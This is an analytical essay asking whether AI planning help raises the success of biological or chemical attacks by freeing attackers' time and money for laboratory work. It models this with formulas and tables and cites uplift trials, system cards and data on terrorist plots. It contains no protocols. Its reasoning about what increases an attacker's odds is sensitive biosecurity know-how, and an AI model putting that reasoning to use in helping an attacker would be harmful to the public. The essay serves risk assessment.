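# Does AI planning help free an attacker's time and money for laboratory work?

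## What is the argument, and what is it a reply to?

Governments and AI companies worry that an AI system could help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack that they could not have managed alone. This help is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much better a person performs with AI than the same person would with only the internet and other ordinary tools. Researchers measure it by comparing how people do on a task with and without an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that legal limits and the danger of the subject lead researchers to use harmless stand-ins for the real task, such as making a medicine. Studies also differ in which ordinary tools they compare AI against. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measured uplift against the tools of 2023 in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system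 card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks).

An attack is a sequence of stages, and help with one may be worth little at the next. The *planning stage* consists of everything before hands-on work, including reading, choosing an approach, designing the work, and finding and ordering what it needs. The *production stage* is the hands-on laboratory work of making the agent. The attacker then has to use the agent, and has to avoid arrest throughout. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from such a sequence by multiplying the number of people with a given training by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and so on. The *binding stage* is the one whose difficulty currently limits the chance of overall success.

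### The bottleneck view

Much of the early research on uplift concerned planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, sorted most of the published work into two threat models: language models that help people gather information and plan, and specialised biological software that helps them design something harmful. Neither covers work at a laboratory bench. A common objection to alarm about AI is that a better plan changes little if nearly everyone who tries fails in the laboratory.

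Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten would-be attackers can produce a workable plan, and one in a hundred of those can carry it out in the laboratory. Nine in a thousand then succeed at both. A perfect planning assistant would raise that to ten in a thousand, while an assistant that doubled the success rate in the laboratory would raise it to eighteen. But the argument holds only if nearly all would-be attackers can already plan. If only one in ten could, a perfect planning assistant would multiply successes by ten, however hard the laboratory work was.

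In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that planning is close to solved, at least as far as instructions go. Researchers published the instructions decades ago, and language models have only made them quicker to find. Beginners lack *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice and can hardly pass on in words. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get one basic manual technique right, and that a novice in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why the work was failing, or might never understand. She cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, which attempted a biological attack and harmed no one. She writes that each step might have looked correct on paper, but the cult's specialists lacked experience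 with the particular steps.

Righetti's own estimates also imply that most people could not do the relevant laboratory work without more advanced AI. He puts the share who could at about 20% of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 1% of those with a science or engineering bachelor's degree and 0.1% of everyone else. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. Part of their evidence is the Active Site trial, a randomised study of 153 people in which language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

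Most objections to the bottleneck view dispute its facts. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single hard step blocks every attempt, and instead compared the barriers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Others point to AI help with laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, though the test consisted of questions rather than laboratory work. Developers have not treated the bottleneck as a reason to be less cautious. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later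 model Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training.

### The reply in five premises

Someone could accept every word of Olvera's essay and still think planning help dangerous. Grant that the laboratory is where most attempts fail. Then the laboratory is also where an attacker would most like to have more time and money, and an AI system that shortens the reading and the ordering may leave more of both. Set out in full, the argument runs:

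1. The actor has a limited total of time, money and attention.
2. Planning uses a real part of that total.
3. AI reduces the part that planning uses.
4. The actor moves the saving to the laboratory.
5. More laboratory effort raises the chance of success.

It follows that AI help with planning raises the chance of success in the laboratory, even if the AI is useless there.

Building an amateur telescope is a harmless example of the same thing. The hard part is grinding and polishing the mirror, which beginners often ruin. Suppose the builder has sixty free evenings and would spend twenty of them reading about optics, choosing a design and ordering parts. If an AI system identifies which zone of the half-polished mirror is too high from a photograph, that is a *direct effect*, because the AI improves the difficult work itself. If it only cuts the preparation from twenty evenings to ten, and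 the builder spends the other ten working on the mirror, that is a *reallocation effect*. The mirror gets fifty evenings of work instead of forty, even though the AI gave no help with grinding or polishing.

A better plan can help in another way, for instance by steering the builder towards a smaller and more forgiving mirror, but the reallocation argument doesn't depend on this. It would hold even if the AI's plan were only as good as the builder's own, as long as it was quicker to produce, so "better plans change little" doesn't fully answer it.

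The conclusion depends on all five premises. A retired builder with free evenings and no eclipse deadline would have spent as long as the mirror needed anyway. Someone who bought a kit has almost no planning time to save. If checking the AI's parts list takes as long as writing one, no time is saved, and if the builder spends the ten saved evenings with family, the mirror gets no extra work. Finally, the problem may be one that practice doesn't fix, such as a flawed piece of glass. In each case the telescope is no better, even though the AI may have really helped with planning.

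Even if the premises are true, the effect might be too small to matter, because it is the product of several fractions. If planning takes a tenth of an actor's time, AI saves half of that, and half of the saved time goes to laboratory work, then only 2.5% of the actor's total time has moved to the laboratory. The laboratory multiplier, meaning laboratory time with AI divided by laboratory time without it, is then about 1.03.

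All five premises are partly empirical, though the first is close to a truism. Everybody's time is limited, so the empirical question is whether that limit constrains attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) gathers figures on terrorism in general that suggest it often does. Among 272 American cases with usable dates, about one in five plots took ten days or less to plan, and 98% took no more than three years. Nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. Most terrorism is technically far simpler than a biological or chemical attack, so these figures indicate how long such people persist and how much they spend, but are a poor guide to how long a laboratory project would take. The figures also cover all preparation together, so they don't show what share of it planning takes, which is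 the subject of the second premise.

Olvera, the strongest statement of the bottleneck view, partly supports the fifth premise. It says people acquire laboratory skill through repetition and "thousands of small failures", which take time. Zhang argues more generally that a patient actor can recover and learn from failed attempts in ways a hurried one cannot. But Olvera adds that people improve by failing repeatedly under somebody who has done the work for years. An attacker who has no mentor and cannot tell why an attempt failed may use the extra weeks to repeat the same mistake. Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker with more time would learn from failed attempts or keep repeating them.

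### Time, money and attention

The argument speaks of saving "resources", and the word hides differences that matter for the fourth premise.

Money is the easiest resource to shift from planning to laboratory work, because an actor who saves a thousand dollars on planning can keep it for a year and then spend it on laboratory space or equipment. But planning is mostly reading and thinking, so it may cost little money. The larger savings would come from avoiding a wrong purchase or replacing a paid adviser.

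Because time cannot be stored, an evening saved on planning in March helps the laboratory work only if the actor can spend it there in March, or if the laboratory work starts earlier and still ends on the same date. A person who finishes planning two months early and has no deadline may start the laboratory work two months early, do as much of it as before, and finish two months sooner. The laboratory stage gets longer only if something outside it fixes the end: savings that will run out, fear of discovery, a chosen date, or the point at which the person would give up. Without such a limit, faster planning brings the attempt forward without making it more likely to succeed.

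Attention is the scarcest of the three for a person working alone, and the hardest to buy. Someone with a full-time job may have free evenings but be too tired to concentrate. Hiring help means telling somebody, which is a risk for an attacker that the telescope builder doesn't face. AI might relieve this shortage. Bengio and colleagues note that handing mental work to a machine can free cognitive resources, but they also collect early evidence of a downside. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. A person who has let a machine do all the reading may start the lab work rested but with a weak grasp of the reasons behind the plan, and that understanding is part of what people rely on when an experiment goes wrong.

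### Three kinds of actor

How far the premises hold depends on who the attacker is. A *lone actor* is one person who pays for everything and does all the work. A *small group* is a handful of people who share the costs and can divide the tasks. A *well-funded programme* is a state programme or a rich organisation for which money is not the main limit.

Published schemes classify attackers differently. Righetti counts up to five people as a "lone wolf", with a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. Zhang puts one to four people in the lowest class of organisation and roughly four to twelve in the next, and scores money separately because a group's size does not determine its funding. Spending also varies widely among well-funded programmes. Righetti cites estimates of $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme, about $60 million for all of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons of mass destruction,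 and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

Time saved on planning is easiest to transfer for a lone actor, who does both the planning and the laboratory work. In a large programme, different people usually do these jobs, so freeing a planner's time doesn't free a technician's. The programme would have to retrain the planner or convert the saved time into money to hire laboratory staff, whom it could probably have hired anyway. A small group falls in between, depending on how strictly its members have divided the work.

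Chan and colleagues also distinguish between the actors, on somewhat different grounds. They expect lone actors to gain information and troubleshooting help but to remain held back by a lack of expertise and by the difficulty of physical execution. Organised groups can turn gains in information into operational capacity by pooling skills and infrastructure. States gain least in relative terms, though even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when added to their specialist staff and advanced facilities.

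### Has anyone stated the argument?

None of the published risk assessments consulted states the argument outright. Several include parts of it, but they usually leave out the step linking time or money saved on planning to extra effort in the laboratory.

Among the assessments of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to making this argument. It says the model may "save even experts in these domains substantial time", and the median expert who tested the model gave it the middle grade on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves meaningful time. It also describes the processes under study as prone to failure, with many bottleneck steps. Anthropic doesn't connect these points, and it comes close to ruling the effect out of scope for its higher threshold, which concerns expert-backed teams making novel weapons. The company concedes that,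 on a very literal reading, many models already give such teams "significant help" by raising their general productivity, but says its policy is not about this kind of risk. It is still uncertain how far AI might speed up actors who already have the expertise.

Other writers think planning help matters for different reasons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the expected harm from terrorism as attempt rate times success rate times severity. They judge that AI-assisted planning probably raises the attempt and success rates, because more people become capable of an attack and their plans improve, while physical barriers limit severity. They make this argument without mentioning spare time. Zhang accepts that AI may shorten attack timelines, and suggests that for a radicalised graduate researcher, who already has the knowledge, the relevant question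 is whether AI helps as a collaborator or planning aid.

The closest published argument is about computer crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' arguments about how many attacks one actor can attempt in a year. Some expected more attempts because AI speeds up the phases that are now slowest. Others replied that each extra attempt raises the risk of detection and requires more infrastructure, and that people must still check the AI's output. The experts moderately agreed that weaker AI systems bring real but limited gains. For the most capable systems, they split on whether faster technical work or these operational constraints would determine the number of attempts.

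## How would saved time and money raise the chance of success?

How much extra laboratory time raises an attacker's chance of success depends on why attempts fail. A quarter more time might raise the chance by a quarter, by almost nothing, or from zero to something. The simple arithmetic below distinguishes these cases, using illustrative numbers unless a named source supplies them.

### How much extra laboratory work a saving buys

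Take an actor with a fixed total of time, T. Without AI, planning uses a fraction s of it, the *planning share*, which leaves (1 − s) × T for the laboratory. AI saves a fraction r of the planning time, the *saving rate*, and so frees r × s × T. The actor then moves a fraction m of the freed time to the laboratory, the *transfer rate*, and the rest goes to sleep, family, a job or an earlier finish. Laboratory time is now (1 − s) × T + m × r × s × T. Dividing this by the original laboratory time cancels T and gives the laboratory multiplier:

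g = 1 + (m × r × s)/(1 − s)

For the telescope builder, s is one third, r is one half and m is 1, so g is 1.25, which matches the rise from forty to fifty evenings spent working on the mirror.

If planning takes a fifth of the time, AI saves half of that, and all the saved time moves to laboratory work (s = 0.2, r = 0.5, m = 1), then g is 1.125. If planning takes half the time and AI saves 80% of it (s = 0.5, r = 0.8, m = 1), g is 1.8. Most of the difference comes from the larger planning share, because s/(1 − s) is four times larger in the second calculation, while the share AI saves, r, is only 1.6 times larger.

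If planning takes no time and the actor moves every saved hour to laboratory work, r and m are both 1 and g reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − s). An actor who spends a fifth of the time on planning can therefore get at most 1.25 times the original laboratory time this way.

| Planning share (s) | g if AI saves half and half of that moves | g if AI saves half and all of it moves | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
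| 10% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 33% | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

The reallocation argument is weak if the laboratory stage is hard because it takes nearly all of an actor's time, since s is then small and there is little to reallocate. The argument works best when the laboratory stage limits success but planning still takes much of the time, as it might for someone who reads for a year and then fails in the laboratory within a month. Such a person could multiply their laboratory work many times over, but from a very small starting amount.

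The ceiling is the same as the one in Amdahl's law, a rule in computing based on an argument Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If part of a program takes a tenth of the running time, making that part 10,000 times faster speeds up the whole program by only 11%. Amdahl's law is about finishing the same work sooner, whereas g measures how much more laboratory work fits into the same total. John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl is closer to what g measures, because he argued that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems.

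The two calculations agree when AI removes all the planning time but differ when it removes only part of it. If planning takes 20% of a project's time (s = 0.2) and AI halves that (r = 0.5), a project takes 90% as long as before. Someone who plans afresh for every attempt could then fit in 1.11 times as many projects, while someone who plans once and then keeps trying gets 1.125 times as much laboratory time.

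The formula also applies to money, with separate values of s, r and m, but the two multipliers can't be added together. If laboratory work uses evenings and dollars in fixed proportions, and the actor has none of either to spare, the smaller multiplier limits how much laboratory work the actor can do. An actor with 1.25 times the evenings but only 1.02 times the money can do 2% more. Since planning may use far more time than money, AI could free evenings that the actor lacks the money to use for laboratory work.

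The saving rate must also be net of the work that AI creates. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that gives consecutive steps to AI and has a worker check only the final output. If any step fails, the worker has to rerun the whole chain. The expected time to finish is therefore the time per try divided by the chance that every step succeeds.

Suppose four planning steps take ten hours by hand, while requesting all four from an AI and checking the result takes two. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, all four are right 66% of the time. Getting a correct result then takes about three hours on average, including repeat attempts, so r is about 0.7. At 70% per step, the average rises to 8.3 hours and r drops to 0.17. At 60%, the average is more than fifteen hours, which is longer than doing the steps by hand.

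So r can be very sensitive to how reliable the AI is. Demirer and colleagues also find that gains come in jumps, because small improvements may have no effect until they make a new division of work worthwhile. Their model assumes that the person checking can recognise a bad result. A beginner often can't, and any error they miss will use up laboratory time later, and r doesn't include that time.

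### From extra attempts to success

Now suppose that laboratory time buys attempts, so that 1.125 times the time means 1.125 times as many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the earlier ones went, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Fertility researchers use the same formula for couples trying to conceive. Sozou and Hartshorne (2012), in *Time to Pregnancy*, compare the process to throwing a die until a six comes up. A couple with a 20% chance per cycle has a 36% chance of conceiving within two cycles, rather than 40%, because the second cycle matters only if the first one fails.

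P cannot rise by a larger factor than g, because each further attempt adds less than the one before it. The attempts that AI makes possible therefore add less, on average, than the ones the actor would have made anyway. When p is small and there are few attempts, P rises almost in proportion to laboratory time, but it rises very little when it is already high. By Sozou and Hartshorne's figures, a couple with a 5.6% chance per cycle has a 50% chance of conceiving within twelve cycles. Doubling the number of cycles would raise that chance to 75%, only 1.5 times as high.

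Whether extra attempts help also depends on why the earlier ones failed. In the first hypothetical case, failure is bad luck. Every actor has a 2% chance of success per attempt and enough laboratory time for five attempts, so P is 9.6%. With g = 1.125, the average number of attempts rises to 5.625 and P rises to 10.7%. P is then 1.12 times as high, an increase nearly as large as the increase in attempts.

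Suppose instead that failure is mostly due to inability. Nine actors in ten could never succeed, and the tenth has a 40% chance per attempt. The average chance of success in five attempts across all ten is 9.2%, almost the same as before, but g = 1.125 raises it only to 9.4%. This is because extra attempts don't help the nine incapable actors and add little for the capable one, who already had a 92% chance.

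| Why attempts fail | P with five attempts | P with g = 1.125 | P with g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck: everyone has a 2% chance per attempt | 9.6% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Inability: one in ten has a 40% chance, the rest none | 9.2% | 9.4% | 9.9% |

Extra time helps attackers who fail because of bad luck, but not those who lack the ability to succeed. In the inability case, where only one attacker in ten is capable, no multiplier can raise P above 10% unless the other nine become capable. AI help at the bench might make them capable, so the direct effect could matter a great deal even where the reallocation effect is close to zero.

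Someone who knew only the overall success rate could not tell which case applied, but a record of successive attempts would help. If failure is bad luck, a sixth attempt has the same 2% chance of success as the first. If most actors are incapable, the average chance is 4% on a first attempt but about 0.3% on a sixth, because nearly all the capable actors have already succeeded and stopped.

Fertility clinics face the same problem. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* (van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues, 2019) compares methods for updating a couple's chances after repeated failure. One model lets the chance per cycle vary between couples, and an extended version adds a group who cannot conceive. With the variation used in the paper's simulation, and without the sterile group, the average chance per cycle among couples who have failed five times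 is 57% of the starting average. The average falls because couples with good chances have left the pool, not because any couple's own chance has changed.

Real attackers presumably fall between the two cases. Righetti's estimates divide people into those who could do the laboratory work and those who could not, which is closer to the case of inability. If the estimates are right, the reallocation effect multiplies a chance of about zero for most people. Olvera's students fit neither case, because their chances improve as they practise.

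### When success rises faster than laboratory time

The cap at g holds only if later attempts are no better than earlier ones. If an actor learns by practice, the extra attempts that AI makes possible come last and are therefore the most likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on. Five attempts then give a 14% chance of at least one success and nine give 37%, so multiplying the number of attempts by 1.8 makes success 2.6 times as likely.

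How quickly people improve at laboratory work has to be measured, but research on repeated failure in other fields suggests that practice won't help everyone. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed people and organisations through 776,721 applications for US medical research grants, 58,111 start-up companies and 170,350 terrorist attacks. If success came by chance alone, the second-to-last attempt in a run of failures should be no better than the first. It was better in all three fields, although the difference for start-ups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

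People who eventually succeeded had not failed more times than people who never succeeded, and the two groups performed about equally well on their first attempts. After that, the eventual successes got better and took less and less time between attempts, while the others neither improved nor sped up.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many components. Before each new attempt, a person either makes a new version of a component or reuses the best one from the last few attempts. People who draw on too few past attempts keep losing their good versions and stop improving after a little early progress. They work no less than the others, but they keep changing components that already worked. People who draw on slightly more past attempts keep improving, so two people who look alike at the start can end up with very different results.

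The terrorism data cover attacks of all kinds and count an attack as a success if it killed at least one person, so they are weak evidence about learning a laboratory technique. But the model suggests that extra laboratory time would be worth more than g to some actors and almost nothing to others, and that counting attempts would not distinguish them.

If the laboratory stage has a minimum cost, savings on planning can raise P more than learning does. If an actor has a budget of 100, planning costs 30 and the laboratory stage needs at least 80, only 70 is left after planning and the project is impossible. If AI cuts the cost of planning to 10, the actor has 90 left and can go ahead. The laboratory budget has grown by only 29%, but P has risen from zero to the chance that a real attempt succeeds.

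In this example the project costs at least 110 without AI and 90 with it, so the jump affects only actors with budgets between those two figures. If actors' budgets were spread evenly between 0 and 200, the share who could afford the project would rise from 45% to 55%, a factor of 1.22. A minimum outlay therefore makes a very large difference to a few people but, across a whole population, may matter no more than an ordinary multiplier. Some of those few would have found the money anyway, for instance by saving for longer or borrowing.

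Someone who knows the money will run out may also never begin. If AI planning saves enough money to change that decision, it adds a new attempt without improving the odds of existing ones. A study that measured only the success rate of people who tried would miss this effect.

### Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism

Economists have made an argument similar to the reallocation argument about ordinary jobs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the same total time on the remaining ones and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take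 more care over strategy.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas explains that AI can raise the value of a worker's output even if it does its tasks less well than the worker did. Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the work is the product of the four qualities. If AI takes over two tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other two. That doubles the quality of each, which on its own multiplies the value of the work by four. The total value therefore rises if AI does its two tasks more than half as well as the worker did. An attacker could likewise gain from AI planning that was somewhat worse than their own if it freed enough time for laboratory work.

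In that example, time on the remaining tasks doubles, so g is 2, but the value of the work can rise fourfold. The chance of success can also rise by a larger factor than laboratory time when the laboratory stage has several steps that must all succeed and failing at one doesn't undo progress on the others. Suppose two steps each have a 2% chance of success per attempt, and the actor has time for five attempts at each. The chance of completing both is 0.9%. With g = 1.8, the actor gets nine attempts at each, and the chance rises to 2.8%, three times as high. The increase is capped at a factor of g when every attempt starts again from the beginning. Having more steps raises the possible multiplier but lowers the starting chance of success to which it applies.

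The focus mechanism's fixed hours fit a lone attacker, and so does its multiplication, since an attack fails if any essential stage fails. Its link between time and quality is more doubtful, because the model gives the worker the same productivity at every task, which aleximas calls a simplifying assumption. A beginner may be a competent reader but hopeless in the laboratory, and doubling the time spent on something a person can't do produces very little, as in the inability case.

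The worker in the model also puts every freed hour into the remaining tasks, so m is 1 by assumption. Gans is more cautious in his essay. He describes a software engineer who uses the freed time to refine a tool because the work is enjoyable, and he mentions deadlines, managers and hopes of promotion as other reasons people put in extra effort. A lone attacker has no manager and may not have a deadline.

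Doing one task can also make a person better at another. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, concludes that automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. If reading about a method helps a person carry it out, an attacker who still does the reading has a smaller r, while one who skips it has more laboratory time but uses it less productively.

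In a group, the person whose time is saved may not be the one who does the laboratory work. Demirer and colleagues count the time lost in a "hand-off" whenever work passes from one worker to another. They also hold everybody's job fixed in the short run, so a planner can't switch to laboratory work at once. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across a whole economy, has the same feature. The more slowly labour moves to the tasks that AI can't yet do, the more those tasks hold back output.

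### Finishing sooner instead

An actor who saves three months on planning could also just finish three months earlier, which would give the police less time to discover the plot. If the chance of being stopped is 3% a month, the chance of lasting d months is 0.97^d. Finishing three months sooner multiplies that chance by 1/0.97^3, or about 1.096.

An actor can use the time saved on planning to finish sooner or to make more laboratory attempts, but cannot use the same months for both. Suppose a project takes twelve months, six for planning and six for five laboratory attempts, and AI halves the planning time. The actor can stop after nine months with the usual five attempts, or continue for twelve and make 7.5 attempts on average. The table shows, for the two earlier cases, the overall chance that the actor remains free until the planned end and succeeds in the laboratory.

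| Why attempts fail | No AI, 12 months | AI, finish after 9 months | AI, stay for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| Mostly inability | 6.4% | 7.0% | 6.8% |

AI planning help raises the actor's overall chance of success whether attempts fail through bad luck or mostly through inability. If the cause is bad luck, the actor does much better by using the saved time to stay in the laboratory. If it is mostly inability, finishing early is slightly better, because more attempts add almost nothing while each month adds risk. Most of the available gain then comes from finishing sooner rather than from shifting time and money to laboratory work.

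The 3% is a guess, and the real figure could be higher. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) identified 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Arrests ended 28 of them, and the other seven led to attempted or completed attacks. Kaplan estimated the average duration at 270 days. If the risk of arrest were constant, about 9% of ongoing plots would have ended in arrest each month, and finishing three months sooner would multiply the chance of avoiding arrest by about 1.3. The 9% is probably too high for plots in general, because Kaplan left out those that fizzled out. Most of the plots in his sample were also bombings and shootings, which may expose a plotter to different risks from a long laboratory project.

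*Terror Queues*, a later set of slides by Kaplan (2026), treats plots as customers in a queue who don't want to be served. Undercover agents and informants are the servers, and a plot succeeds if it leaves the queue before an agent finds it. The rate of successful attacks is the completion rate multiplied by the number of undetected plots. Delaying terrorists is therefore one of Kaplan's four ways to reduce attacks, along with better detection, faster interdiction and more agents. In this model, AI that shortened planning would increase successful attacks, even if none of the saved time went to the laboratory.

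The risk is also probably higher during laboratory work than during planning, because private reading attracts less attention. An actor who replaces three months of planning with three months of laboratory work therefore spends more time at the higher risk. Suppose the monthly risk is 1% during planning and 5% during laboratory work. In the twelve-month example, moving three months to the laboratory then cuts the chance of remaining free from 69% to 61%. If failure is bad luck, the extra attempts still raise the overall chance of success by a factor of about 1.3. If failure is mostly inability, the overall chance falls by about 6%, and the actor would have done better not to spend the saved time in the laboratory.

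## How much planning time and money does AI save?

To measure the saving rate r directly, researchers would let people with and without AI work until their plans met the same standard, then compare the hours. Most studies of AI and biology instead give both groups the same number of hours and compare the plans.

A gain in design quality is hard to convert into time saved. Suppose a telescope builder working alone produces a design worth 60 points out of 100 after twenty evenings, while a builder with AI reaches 60 points after eight evenings and 75 after twenty. A study that compares their designs only after twenty evenings finds a gain of 15 points. The time saving is twelve evenings, so r is 0.6, but calculating it requires knowing when the builder with AI reached 60 points. The reallocation argument depends on the time saving, because the builder frees time for making the mirror only by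 finishing the design early.

### Planning exercises with fixed hours

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested the language models of summer 2023 for RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, each with one team that had only the internet and two that also had an AI model. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9. Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than those made without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and none of the twelve plans reached the satisfactory range.

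The teams' comments on time were mixed. One team thought its model "just saves time" and that it offered nothing beyond the literature. Another thought its model "maybe slowed us down", and that checking the answers might cancel out any gain. An extra team wrote the highest-scoring plan, and Mouton and colleagues attributed the quality of its biology to diligent reading rather than to the AI. Walsh (2024) argued that such findings were not conclusive. They are now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than three years old.

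Newer models improved people's plans in trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan. Those using Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic removed the models' safeguards for these trials, so the results don't account for any time an ordinary user would lose to refusals.

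Anthropic ran a similar trial for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. It gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so the trial can't show how long one takes to write, with or without AI, and the gain in quality can't be converted into hours saved.

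Anthropic also had the model attempt the task alone five times. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the average for people who had spent up to 16 hours working with it. Someone willing to accept a protocol with four critical failures could therefore have had one with almost no work, so r is close to 1 at that low standard. Someone who needs a working protocol still has to find and correct the failures, which may be most of the job.

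*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring time. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave hard computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Access to several AI models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4-fold, but the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

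The study tracked both groups' progress by having participants submit their best answer so far every thirty minutes. People without AI hardly improved, while AI users kept improving on most of the tests. On the three tests that gave credit for partly correct answers, AI users were ahead at every checkpoint. They therefore matched the other group's final standard very early, but that standard was so low that reaching it quickly is worth little. If people without AI would never have reached the AI users' standard, then AI gave its users an ability they lacked rather than saving them time.

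Even the hours each group spent would be hard to interpret. Participants could stop once they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, so a short session without AI may mean that the person gave up rather than worked efficiently.

AI made no significant difference on the 13-hour task, where people without AI scored 0.58 and people with it scored 0.53. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this let participants read one document instead of searching the literature. An omission in the instructions makes this result less reliable than the others. But if their explanation is right, AI helps a novice mainly by finding the right information, and saves much less for someone who already has it.

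### What experts think they save

The most direct statements about time come from more than a dozen experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Their median grade was 2 out of 4, two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. A 2 covers saving meaningful time, but also giving specific, usable information and filling gaps in neighbouring fields, so an expert could have given a 2 for those other reasons. The grade also doesn't specify how many hours the model saved.

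The experts were more specific about reading, reporting that the model fitted weeks of literature synthesis across several disciplines into a single session. If that means three 40-hour weeks became one eight-hour day, the saving rate for reading is 0.93. If reading takes half of all planning time and AI saves no time on the other half, r for planning as a whole is at most 0.47.

Several experts independently concluded that the model helped users most with subjects they knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. If so, AI will seem to save the most time on subjects where users are least able to check its answers.

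Later models are stronger. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then concluded that Mythos 5.1 still could not replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that model's system card, describes the improvement over Mythos 5 as greater speed and breadth rather than a new kind of ability. Greater speed should raise r, but these judgements about the models' abilities include no estimate of hours saved.

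### Felt and measured savings

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

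This was a hard test for AI. The developers had on average five years' experience with their project, whereas an attacker planning unfamiliar work would have little or none. The developers used tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks, which found speedups of 56% and 21%.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before spent 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers spent 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the savings, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI, which is an r of 0.9.

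The developers had trouble recording their hours because many did something else while an AI agent worked. An attacker could do the same, so AI may reduce the hours a planner spends on a task by more than it reduces the time from start to finish. The planner could use the hours saved for laboratory work.

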